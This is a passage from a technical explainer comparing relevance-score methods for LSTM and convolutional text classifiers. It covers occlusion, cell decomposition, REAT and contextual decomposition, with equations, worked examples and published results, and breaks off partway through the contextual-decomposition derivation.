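# Explaining LSTM and convolutional text classifiers: cell decomposition compared with gradient-based attribution

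## What do these networks compute, and what is a relevance score?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, or "medicine" or "electronics" for a newsgroup post. Two kinds of neural network were widely used for this in the 2010s, before transformers (the architecture behind present-day language models) displaced them. A convolutional network slides a set of small pattern detectors along the text. A recurrent network processes the words one at a time and updates a memory after each; the long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the usual choice for language. Both kinds output a probability for each class without explaining it. Attribution methods try to explain a single prediction by giving each input word a relevance score, a number for how much that word counted for or against a given class.

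The methods often contradict each other. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, trained an LSTM on Yelp reviews and examined one containing the negative phrase "used to be my favorite". Four existing methods, which work by taking gradients, removing words or splitting up the LSTM's memory, gave "favorite" a neutral or strongly negative score. The paper's own method, contextual decomposition, gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The network and the prediction were the same throughout, so the methods disagree about whether "favorite" counted against the business or counted in its favour but was outweighed by the words before it.

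Which relevance scores to trust may depend on the network. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological prediction*, Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) initially proposed decomposition for LSTMs and gradients for convolutional networks, but they withdrew one of these two recommendations within months.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they often see the methods disagree. The researchers also measured rank agreement, the share of the top-ranked words that two methods put in exactly the same position. It was below 0.1 in most cases for an LSTM that sorted news stories by topic. This measure is strict, since two methods can pick the same words and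 still score low if they order them differently. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) shows a film-review sentence on which five methods chose largely the same words for an LSTM, in somewhat different orders, but different words for the transformer BERT. This is only one sentence, but it suggests that how much the methods disagree varies with the network.

### From words to class scores

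The network first replaces each word with a vector of numbers, called its embedding, because it can't do arithmetic on words. Poerner and colleagues used 300 numbers per word for their topic and review classifiers. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network. We write $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the embedding of the word at position $t$, and $X$ for the whole text of $T$ words.

The core of the network then turns the $T$ embeddings into a single vector $\mathbf{h}$ of fixed length, whatever the length of the text. Convolutional and recurrent networks differ only in how they do this. The last step is common to both. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ and a constant $b_k$, which give the class score

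$$s_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k ,$$

and a function called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(s_{k'})} .$$

The class score $s_k$ depends only on evidence about class $k$, while the probability $p_k$ depends on the scores of all classes. A word can therefore raise the probability of "positive" just by lowering the score of "negative", so explanations of $s_k$ and $p_k$ can differ even when both are correct.

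### The convolutional network

The standard design has one convolutional layer and goes back to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, set it out as follows. Take every run of $\ell$ consecutive words, an n-gram, and lay its embeddings end to end to form one long vector $\mathbf{u}_i$, where $i$ is the position of the first word. A filter $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a weight vector of the same length. The filter's response to the n-gram is their dot product, and the network keeps only the largest response in the whole text:

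$$F_{ij} = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j , \qquad h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_i F_{ij}\big) .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Taking the maximum over all positions goes by the name of global max pooling. (Poerner and colleagues apply ReLU before the maximum instead of after it. The result is the same, since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers.)

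Max pooling discards most of the text by keeping only each filter's highest response. Poerner and colleagues used 150 filters, each with a window of five words, so their network passes on 150 numbers. An n-gram that doesn't score highest on any filter has no influence on the class scores. One that does may still not matter, because its response can be low if nothing else in the text scored higher. Jacovi and colleagues set a threshold for each filter in a film-review classifier and zeroed every pooled value below it. This removed roughly 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly.

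What survives is easy to divide among words, because a dot product is a sum. In a network trained on reviews of electronics, one filter responded to "poorly designed junk" with 7.31, of which "poorly" supplied 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87. The same can be done for the whole class score. Let $i_j$ be the winning position for filter $j$, and $\mathbf{f}_j^{(r)}$ the slice of the filter that lines up with word $r$ of the n-gram, counting from zero. Leaving out any constants inside the filters,

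$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{j:\,h_j>0} w_{kj} \sum_{r=0}^{\ell-1} \mathbf{x}_{i_j+r} \cdot \mathbf{f}_j^{(r)} .$$

As long as max pooling selects the same n-grams and the same filter outputs stay above zero, this is a linear function of the embeddings. If the text changes enough for max pooling to select a different n-gram, a different linear function applies, so the function as a whole is piecewise linear. In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to networks with further ReLU layers after the pooling. They extracted the local linear models from those layers and traced them back through the max pooling to the n-grams.

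### The LSTM and its relatives

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word, a cell state $\mathbf{c}_t$, which is its memory, and a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$, which is a filtered view of that memory. Both start at zero. At each word it computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{f}_t &= \sigma(W_f \mathbf{x}_t + V_f \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
\mathbf{i}_t &= \sigma(W_i \mathbf{x}_t + V_i \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
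\mathbf{o}_t &= \sigma(W_o \mathbf{x}_t + V_o \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\mathbf{g}_t &= \tanh(W_g \mathbf{x}_t + V_g \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_g) && \text{(candidate values)}\\
\mathbf{c}_t &= \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{g}_t + \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1} && \text{(new material plus kept memory)}\\
\mathbf{h}_t &= \mathbf{o}_t \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_t)
\end{aligned}
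$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so its output can act as a gate. An entry near 0 blocks the number it multiplies, and an entry near 1 lets it through. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs, which is called saturation and causes problems for gradient-based attribution. At each word, the LSTM keeps a fraction of its old memory, adds a gated portion of new material and outputs part of the result. The network computes the class scores from the final hidden state $\mathbf{h}_T$. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second LSTM that reads the text from right to left, and uses the outputs of both.

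The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a slimmer design in which one vector does both jobs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{z}_t &= \sigma(W_z \mathbf{x}_t + V_z \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_z), \qquad
\mathbf{r}_t = \sigma(W_r \mathbf{x}_t + V_r \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_r)\\
\mathbf{g}_t &= \tanh\big(W \mathbf{x}_t + V(\mathbf{r}_t \odot \mathbf{h}_{t-1}) + \mathbf{b}\big)\\
\mathbf{h}_t &= \mathbf{z}_t \odot \mathbf{h}_{t-1} + (1-\mathbf{z}_t) \odot \mathbf{g}_t
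\end{aligned}
$$

In a GRU, the update gate $\mathbf{z}_t$ sets the mix of old memory and new information, so storing more new information means keeping less old memory.

*Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bradbury, Merity and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), which computes its gates and candidate values by convolution over a few neighbouring words, without using a hidden state from earlier steps. Only the gated running sum passes from one word to the next.

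The convolutional network multiplies word embeddings only by fixed weights, so each word's share of a filter response can be calculated directly. An LSTM multiplies gates by signals, and both depend on the words. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the product is 2, but the equations don't determine how much of that 2 belongs to the word that set the gate and how much to the word that supplied the signal. An attribution method therefore needs its own rule for dividing the product. The LSTM then squashes the result and repeats these steps at the next word.

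### Two paths from an early word to the output

Some of this can be untangled. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, expanded the cell-state equation back to the start of the text:

$$\mathbf{c}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbf{i}_t \odot \prod_{m=t+1}^{T} \mathbf{f}_m \Big) \odot \mathbf{g}_t .$$

The LSTM's final memory is a sum with one term per word. Each term is what the LSTM added to its memory at that word, scaled down by every later forget gate. What remains of each word's contribution reaches the output through this additive path.

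But an early word also changes the hidden state, which affects the gates and candidate values at the next word and, through them, at every later word. Through this multiplicative path, an early word can change other words' deposits and how much of them the LSTM keeps. In "used to be my favorite", the additive path could carry a negative deposit from "used to be" to the end, while the multiplicative path could turn the deposit at "favorite" from positive to negative, and the class score might be the same either way.

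*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) describes LSTMs with hand-set weights that differ in how they carry information forward. One reports whether a string has more a's than b's. It has a single memory cell, and its gates stay open. Each a adds about 0.46 to the cell and each b subtracts the same amount, so the cell holds about 0.92 after "aaab". All the information travels by the additive path, which makes each letter's contribution easy to see. Another LSTM simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed list of states as it reads letters. Its forget gate clears the cell at every step, so the first letter can influence later steps only through the hidden state. A method that tracked only the memory cell would attribute the whole output to the last letter.

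Hao also built one network of each type for the same task, finding certain pairs of letters in a string, adjacent or not. Both networks always give the right answer. For the string "aacb", that answer depends on the two a's and the b, yet the attribution scores differed between the two networks, and some of them highlighted the irrelevant c or missed an a. The scores therefore depend on an LSTM's weights as well as its architecture.

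To study which path trained LSTMs use, Levy and colleagues retrained them with parts missing. On a standard language-modelling test, where the network predicts the next word and a lower score is better, the full LSTM scored 83.9. A version whose gates and candidate values ignored the hidden state, which leaves only the additive path, scored 83.3, and a version with no gates and no memory cell scored 140.9. In translation, where a higher score is better, the additive-only version did slightly worse than the full LSTM, scoring 36.98 against 38.19. These results are good evidence that the additive path alone can achieve most of the full LSTM's performance. They are weaker evidence about how an ordinary LSTM behaves, because a network that has both paths can use both, and none of the four tasks in the study was text classification.

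### What makes a relevance score right

Poerner and colleagues define an explanation method as a function $\phi(t, k, X)$ that takes a position, a class and a text and returns a number. If $\phi(t,k,X)$ is larger than $\phi(t',k,X)$, the word at $t$ contributed more than the word at $t'$ towards labelling the text as $k$. The class need not be the one the network chose, so one can ask which words contributed towards "negative" in a review that the network classified as positive. The same word will usually get a different score for each class. The definition ranks the words but does not set a scale for the scores. This fits how practitioners treat the scores. Of the 25 whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable.

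It also leaves open what would make the order correct. People easily confuse two standards. Scores are faithful if they reflect what the network actually used, and plausible if they match what a person would mark as important. Poerner and colleagues give an example from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on twenty topics. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network trained on these posts may well learn that the name is a sign of electronics. A human annotator marking the words that make one of Kolstad's posts about electronics did not pick the name, but an explanation method applied to a convolutional network did. The method's choice is implausible, but it is faithful if the network relies on the name. In that case, a method that passed over the name in favour of "radio" would give a plausible but misleading explanation.

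A misleading explanation is the more dangerous kind because it gives readers no reason to doubt it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

The positive score that contextual decomposition gives "favorite" looks right, and Murdoch and colleagues support it by noting that a logistic regression gives the word a weight in the 93rd percentile. But that weight describes a different model, and Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object to such comparisons because a linear model of word counts ignores order and context, which an LSTM can take into account. The LSTM may have learned that "favorite" after "used to be" indicates negative sentiment, in which case the negative score would be the faithful one. The methods may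 also measure different things, since contextual decomposition is meant to isolate what a phrase contributes by itself, whereas removing a word tests its effect in context.

The faithfulness of an explanation is hard to check because there is no known correct explanation of a trained network to compare it with. Researchers use indirect tests instead. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models, so validation remains an open problem.

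### Taking a word away

The most direct way to find out whether a network used "Kolstad" is to take the name out and run the network again. Occlusion replaces the word's embedding with zeros and leaves the gap in place. Omission deletes the word and closes the gap. In both cases the relevance score is the fall in the class score:

$$\phi_{\text{occ}}(t,k,X) = s_k(X) - s_k(X \text{ with } \mathbf{x}_t = 0), \qquad
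\phi_{\text{omit}}(t,k,X) = s_k(X) - s_k(X \text{ without word } t) .$$

A positive score means that the word supported the class. Since neighbouring words often carry the same evidence, Poerner and colleagues also remove longer stretches. To score a word using trigrams, they delete each of the three trigrams that contain it, one at a time, and average the changes.

Arras and colleagues distinguish a version of occlusion that uses the fall in probability instead of the fall in class score. This choice can greatly change a word's relevance. Suppose a review has class scores of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", and that zeroing one word leaves the first unchanged and raises the second to 1.5. The word has zero relevance for "positive" by class score, but a relevance of 0.20 by probability, because the probability of "positive" drops from 0.82 to 0.62.

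Occlusion and omission require no knowledge of the network's internals, so they are natural baselines for more sophisticated methods. They are slow because they require one extra run of the network for every word, or about 160 runs for a Yelp review of average length. They also underrate repeated evidence. If a review calls the food "awful" twice and once would have been enough, removing either "awful" changes little, so both get a low score.

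In a convolutional network, for example, zeroing the word "poorly" in "poorly designed junk" lowers the filter's response to that trigram by 5.47, from 7.31 to 1.84. But if another trigram in the review scores 6.00 on the same filter, it becomes the new maximum, and the pooled value falls by only 1.31. The arithmetic split therefore gives "poorly" a score of 5.47, and occlusion gives it 1.31. Neither score is a mistake, because the split divides up the response that the network computed, while occlusion compares that response with the response to a different text.

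Changing the text creates problems for an LSTM. Omitting a word can break the grammar and leave a phrase such as "used to be my", which the network would rarely have seen in training. Occlusion keeps the word's position and sets its embedding to zero, but the LSTM still processes that step. Its gates and candidate values also depend on the previous hidden state and the bias terms, so the forget gate still shrinks the old memory and the input gate still adds new values. The occlusion score therefore measures a word's effect relative to a step with zero input, which can itself affect the output.

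## How does cell decomposition credit the words an LSTM reads?

Cell decomposition needs only the original text, unlike occlusion and omission. It runs the LSTM once, records the gates and cell states, and divides the class score among the words according to what each added to the cell state. In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) derived two such word scores, which differ in how they treat forgetting.

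Both start from the class score, which for an LSTM is

$$s_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \big(\mathbf{o}_T \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_T)\big) + b_k .$$

The output gate $\mathbf{o}_T$ and the class weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ only multiply. What remains is to split $\tanh(\mathbf{c}_T)$ into one part per word.

### Two ways to split the memory

The simpler method looks at how much the memory changed at each word. The cell state starts at zero, and $\tanh(0)=0$, so the changes add up to the final value:

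$$\tanh(\mathbf{c}_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\tanh(\mathbf{c}_t) - \tanh(\mathbf{c}_{t-1})\big).$$

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Applying the output gate and class weights to each change gives the cell-difference score:

$$\phi_{\text{diff}}(t,k,X) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \Big(\mathbf{o}_T \odot \big(\tanh(\mathbf{c}_t) - \tanh(\mathbf{c}_{t-1})\big)\Big).$$

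Murdoch and Szlam write this as a product instead of a sum. Softmax uses $\exp(s_k)$, so they give each word the factor $\exp(\phi_{\text{diff}})$. A factor of 1 means the word didn't change the class's score, and a factor above 1 means the word raised it.

An LSTM may store information at one word and erase it ten words later. The cell-difference score still gives the earlier word full credit and attributes the loss to the word where the LSTM erased the information. Murdoch and Szlam found that this produced many false positives, meaning high scores for words that don't matter to the output.

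Their second score uses the expansion of the cell state into one term per word. Write $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t$ for the fraction of the memory after word $t$ that survives to the end of the text:

$$\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t = \prod_{m=t+1}^{T} \mathbf{f}_m , \qquad \boldsymbol{\kappa}_T = 1 .$$

The part of word $t$'s deposit that survives is $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t \odot \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{g}_t$. Adding up the surviving deposits of the first $t$ words gives $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_t$, which is the memory after word $t$, shrunk by every later forget gate. The same cancelling sum therefore works with $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_t$ in place of $\mathbf{c}_t$, and gives the additive score:

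$$\phi_{\text{add}}(t,k,X) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \Big(\mathbf{o}_T \odot \big[\tanh(\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_t) - \tanh(\boldsymbol{\kappa}_{t-1} \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

"Cell decomposition" usually means this additive score. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, the retitled version of their paper, express it through a quantity they call net load:

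$$\mathrm{nl}(t,k,X) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \big(\mathbf{o}_T \odot \tanh(\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_t)\big), \qquad
\phi_{\text{add}}(t,k,X) = \mathrm{nl}(t,k,X) - \mathrm{nl}(t-1,k,X).$$

The net load after word $t$ is the evidence for class $k$ that the memory holds at that point and keeps until the end of the text. It starts at zero and ends at $s_k - b_k$. A word's relevance is how much it raises or lowers the net load.

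In a GRU the update gate $\mathbf{z}_t$ does the work of the forget gate and there is no final tanh, so Poerner and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{nl}(t,k,X) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \Big(\Big(\prod_{m=t+1}^{T} \mathbf{z}_m\Big) \odot \mathbf{h}_t\Big).$$

Substituting the GRU's update equation gives a gain in net load at word $t$ of $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \big(\prod_{m>t} \mathbf{z}_m \odot (1-\mathbf{z}_t) \odot \mathbf{g}_t\big)$. Here $(1-\mathbf{z}_t) \odot \mathbf{g}_t$ is the new material from word $t$, which all later update gates reduce and $\mathbf{w}_k$ weights by class.

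### A worked example

Suppose an LSTM has a single memory cell, an output gate of 1 and a class weight of 1. Three words add 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5 to the cell. The forget gate is 0.9 at the second word and 0.5 at the third.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New material | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Cell state after the word | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.81 | |
| Deposit surviving at the end | 0.36 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
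| Cell-difference score | 0.664 | −0.113 | 0.118 | 0.670 |
| Additive score | 0.345 | −0.045 | 0.369 | 0.670 |

Both sets of scores add up to $\tanh(0.81)$, or 0.670, apart from rounding. But word 1's cell-difference score is more than five times word 3's, while its additive score is slightly lower than word 3's.

At word 3, the LSTM halves the old cell state from 0.62 to 0.31 and adds 0.5, so the cell state rises by only 0.19. The cell-difference score credits word 3 with this net rise. It also credits word 1 with the full 0.8 it added, although only 0.36 of that reaches the output. The additive score uses the amounts that survive, which are 0.36 for word 1 and 0.5 for word 3.

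Even so, the additive scores (0.345 and 0.369) are closer together than the deposits because of how the method divides the final tanh. As Murdoch and colleagues point out, the cancelling sum needs its terms in some order, and the 2017 score uses reading order. But the LSTM applies the final tanh to the whole memory at once, so nothing in that step favours one order over another. Counting backwards from word 3 would give word 3 a score of 0.462 and word 1 a score of 0.248. The tanh curve is steepest near zero, so among deposits of the same sign, the one counted first gets the most credit for its size.

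### Turning scores into rules

Murdoch and Szlam tested their scores by using them to build a much simpler classifier from a list of phrases. If the scores identify the phrases that an LSTM relies on, this classifier should reproduce much of the LSTM's performance.

The method first collects phrases of one to five consecutive words in which every word has a factor above 1.1 for one of the classes. A phrase's contribution to a class is the product of its words' factors. The method averages this contribution over all occurrences of the phrase, divides the average for one class by the average for the other, and ranks the phrases by the result. The final classifier finds the highest-ranked phrase that occurs in a document and outputs the class attached to it, ignoring the rest of the document.

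They did this for LSTMs trained on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The top phrases included "worst customer service ever" for negative Yelp reviews and "well worth your time" for positive film reviews. They also adapted the method to WikiMovies, a set of over 100,000 questions about films paired with Wikipedia articles. The LSTM reads an article with a summary of the question attached to each word, and estimates how likely each candidate answer is to be correct. The patterns for this task end at a candidate answer, as in "film adapted from" followed by any name.

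The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data.

| Classifier | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from additive scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from cell-difference scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Taking account of forgetting raised accuracy by about five points on Yelp and WikiMovies. On the Treebank, the cell-difference rules did better by 1.2 points, or about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences, which could easily be chance. Yelp reviews are much longer than Treebank sentences, so an LSTM can forget more while reading them. Murdoch and Szlam also note that longer documents give more opportunities for false positives. On WikiMovies, the advantage depended heavily on the type of question. The additive, cell-difference and gradient rules scored 65,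 42 and 21% on questions about a film's genre, but all three scored 84% on questions about its year of release.

Murdoch and Szlam compared decomposition with a weak baseline, the gradient norm. The gradient is a vector that measures how fast an output changes as each number in a word's embedding changes, and the norm is its length. The norm is never negative, so a word that counts strongly against a class can score as high as one that counts strongly for it. They did not test gradient × input, the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding, which gives a score that can be positive or negative. The gap of 21.5 points on Yelp therefore doesn't show that decomposition beats gradients in general.

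The test also measures faithfulness only indirectly, because it compares the rules' answers with the correct labels rather than with the LSTM's predictions. "Waste of time" is a good sign of a negative review whether or not a particular LSTM relies on it, and a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words, reached 82.6% on the Treebank without using an LSTM. Averaging over all occurrences of a phrase also hides errors in individual explanations. The rules fail where context changes a phrase's meaning. One review praised a film as a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", and the LSTM correctly classified it as positive, but the rule for "mess" classified it as negative.

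Comparing the additive and cell-difference rules is more informative because they differ only in how they treat forgetting. Murdoch and Szlam's example of a WikiMovies question about the cast of *West Is West* supports the same conclusion. The additive scores highlighted "it stars" and the actor's name and gave most other words a factor of 1, while the cell-difference scores varied widely from word to word.

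### Words that act through the gates

The additive score treats the gate values as fixed, so it misses the effect of a word that sets a gate without adding anything to the memory.

Suppose an LSTM with one memory cell reads a text that ends with "fun but". The word "fun" adds 0.8 to the empty cell, then "but" adds nothing and sets the forget gate to 0.1, which reduces the cell to 0.08. With an output gate and class weight of 1, the class score is tanh(0.08) ≈ 0.080. Cell decomposition credits all of this score to "fun" and none to "but". If "but" were deleted and the output gate stayed at 1, the class score would rise to tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.664, so omission gives "but" a score of −0.584.

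The cell-difference score for "but" is also −0.584. This method attributes the forgetting at each step to the word read at that step. The attribution is crude because the forget gate also depends on the previous hidden state, so earlier words may contribute to the forgetting. Still, the additive score, which did better in the rule-extraction test, doesn't attribute forgetting to any word.

Cell decomposition also credits the wrong word when an earlier word changes what the LSTM adds to its cell state at a later one. If "used to be" makes the amount added at "favorite" negative, the method assigns all of it to "favorite". This helps explain why it does badly on phrases of mixed sentiment.

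The extreme case is an LSTM that behaves like a plain recurrent network. If all its forget gates are 0 and its input and output gates are 1, the equations reduce to

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh\big(\tanh(W_g\mathbf{x}_t + V_g\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_g)\big).$$

The hidden state can carry information from the first word to the last. But $\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t$ is zero for every word except the last, so the net load stays at zero until the final step and then jumps to $s_k - b_k$. The last word gets all the relevance, as it would in Hao's hand-built automaton. The scores still add up exactly to the class score minus the constant, so a correct total is not evidence that the method divided the credit correctly.

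Even a forget gate that stays almost fully open can erase most of what an early word added to the cell. In a 160-word Yelp review, a forget gate of 0.99 at every step would leave about 20% of the first word's contribution at the end, and a forget gate of 0.95 would leave about 0.03%. At 0.95, the decomposition gives nearly all the credit to late words, even if early words influenced what the LSTM stored later.

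Levy and colleagues' results with retrained LSTMs suggest that ordinary language tasks don't require an LSTM to work like a plain recurrent network. When only the candidate values ignored the hidden state, a question-answering system improved slightly, from 77.5 to 78.2 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The additive-only version scored 76.6. So what the LSTM stores at a word seems to need little context. The problem with "but" remains, because even in the additive-only version each word sets a forget gate that shrinks everything earlier words added to the cell, and cell decomposition would give the word no credit for that.

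Poerner and colleagues found the method less consistent on other gated networks than on LSTMs. They suggest that it may work less well on GRUs because GRUs often reorganise their memory abruptly. Quasi-recurrent networks should suit the method because only the additive path connects their steps. But each addition to memory is computed from a window of words (five in Poerner and colleagues' topic and review classifiers), and the method can credit the wrong word in that window.

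### A version for several kinds of network

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, set out to make decomposition work across GRUs, LSTMs and bidirectional networks. They begin with a naive score that credits each word with the change in the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot (\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_{t-1})$. Like the cell-difference score, it ignores later forgetting. Their repair, called REAT, assumes that each step keeps a fraction $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t$ of the old hidden state and adds new evidence to it:

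$$\phi_{\text{REAT}}(t,k,X) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \Big[(\mathbf{h}_t - \boldsymbol{\alpha}_t \odot \mathbf{h}_{t-1}) \odot \prod_{m=t+1}^{T} \boldsymbol{\alpha}_m\Big].$$

The term in round brackets is the new evidence at word $t$, and the product is the fraction of it that remains. In a GRU, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t$ is the update gate, and the result is algebraically the same as the score Poerner and colleagues had already derived from net load. For a bidirectional network, REAT decomposes each direction separately and adds the two scores.

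An LSTM's hidden state doesn't follow this rule exactly, because of the tanh and the changing output gate. Du and colleagues approximate the cell state by $\mathbf{h}_t / \mathbf{o}_t$, which amounts to ignoring the tanh, and obtain $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t = \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{o}_t / \mathbf{o}_{t-1}$. When this goes into the formula, most of the output gates cancel:

$$\phi_{\text{REAT}}(t,k,X) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \Big(\mathbf{o}_T \odot \big[\boldsymbol{\kappa}_t \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_t) - \boldsymbol{\kappa}_{t-1} \odot \tanh(\mathbf{c}_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

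REAT differs from Murdoch and Szlam's additive score only in multiplying the memory by the forget gates after the tanh instead of before it. In the one-cell example, the scores become 0.299, −0.023 and 0.394, with the same total. REAT therefore accounts for forgetting, as the additive score already did for LSTMs, but still gives words no credit for setting gates.

Du and colleagues also present REAT as a way to score phrases, and argue that word scores can't show how "not" changes the effect of "dislike". But their phrase formula is another cancelling sum, and it equals the total of the word scores in the phrase, so it can't show an interaction between words that those scores miss.

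To measure faithfulness, they took 142 Treebank reviews with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part each method scored higher, and recorded the fall in the predicted class's probability. For the LSTM, the average fall was 0.318 with REAT. The next highest was 0.253, with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. The naive score gave 0.207 and gradient × input 0.199. For the GRU, however, REAT was only slightly ahead of gradient × input, at 0.311 against 0.301. The test is coarse because each method has only two parts to choose between, and a difference of 0.01 over 142 reviews means little.

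To test plausibility, Du and colleagues selected reviews containing both a clearly positive and a clearly negative adjective, and counted how often the positive one got the higher score for the positive class. For the LSTM on 78 Treebank reviews, REAT succeeded in 89.7% of cases, the naive score in 87.2% and gradient × input in 80.8%. On 99 Yelp reviews, REAT and the naive score tied at 83.8%, one review ahead of gradient × input. The gradient norm scored 42.3% and 44.4%, below the 50% expected by chance, which confirms that it was a weak baseline in the rule-extraction test. The comparison did not include cell decomposition, so these results don't show whether it matters which side of the tanh the forget gates go on.

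Du and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from one misclassified review. Their LSTM labeled a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT attributed the largest contribution to "terribly". Replacing that word with "extremely" turned the prediction positive with 81.29% confidence, and replacing it with "very" did so with 99.53%. These substitutions support REAT's explanation of what the LSTM did, even though "terribly" is not a plausible reason to read the review as negative.

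Later work also splits the memory of newer recurrent networks into contributions from individual inputs. Selective state-space models such as Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, compute the gates in each layer without using that layer's previous memory. This removes the route through the hidden state that complicates cell decomposition on LSTMs. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) unrolls the memory of Mamba and two related designs into a map of how much each token, a word or piece of a word, contributes at every position. *LaTIM* (2025) also derives token contributions for Mamba. *READ* (2026) does this for video classifiers, using a single run of the network to write the final memory exactly as a sum of one contribution per token, but getting from the memory to the class score still requires an approximation.

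## How does contextual decomposition score phrases?

Cell decomposition treats an LSTM's gates as fixed, so "but" gets no credit for making the network forget "fun". Contextual decomposition splits the gates as well as the memory. Murdoch and colleagues designed it to score any run of consecutive words, including single words. A phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores, and the difference measures how the words interact.

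### Splitting every state in two

Choose a phrase that runs from word $q$ to word $r$. At every step, the method writes both of the LSTM's vectors as a sum of two parts:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \boldsymbol{\beta}_t + \boldsymbol{\gamma}_t , \qquad \mathbf{c}_t = \boldsymbol{\beta}^c_t + \boldsymbol{\gamma}^c_t .$$

The $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ parts hold what comes from the phrase alone. The $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ parts hold everything else, including whatever the phrase produced jointly with other words. All of them start at zero. At the end of the text, the class score splits in the same way:

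$$s_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \boldsymbol{\beta}_T + \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \boldsymbol{\gamma}_T + b_k ,$$

and $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \boldsymbol{\beta}_T$ is the phrase's relevance score.

The hard part is carrying the split through a step of the LSTM. The input gate, for example, is

$$\mathbf{i}_t = \sigma(W_i \mathbf{x}_t + V_i \boldsymbol{\beta}_{t-1} + V_i \boldsymbol{\gamma}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_i),$$

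where $\sigma$ acts on the sum of four terms: the current word, the phrase part of the previous hidden state, the remainder and the bias. Each term needs a share of the gate's value. Cell decomposition solved a similar problem in the final tanh by adding the words in reading order. These four terms have no natural order, so contextual decomposition averages over the possible orders. For two terms, the share of the first is

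$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12 \Big( \big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big] \Big).$$

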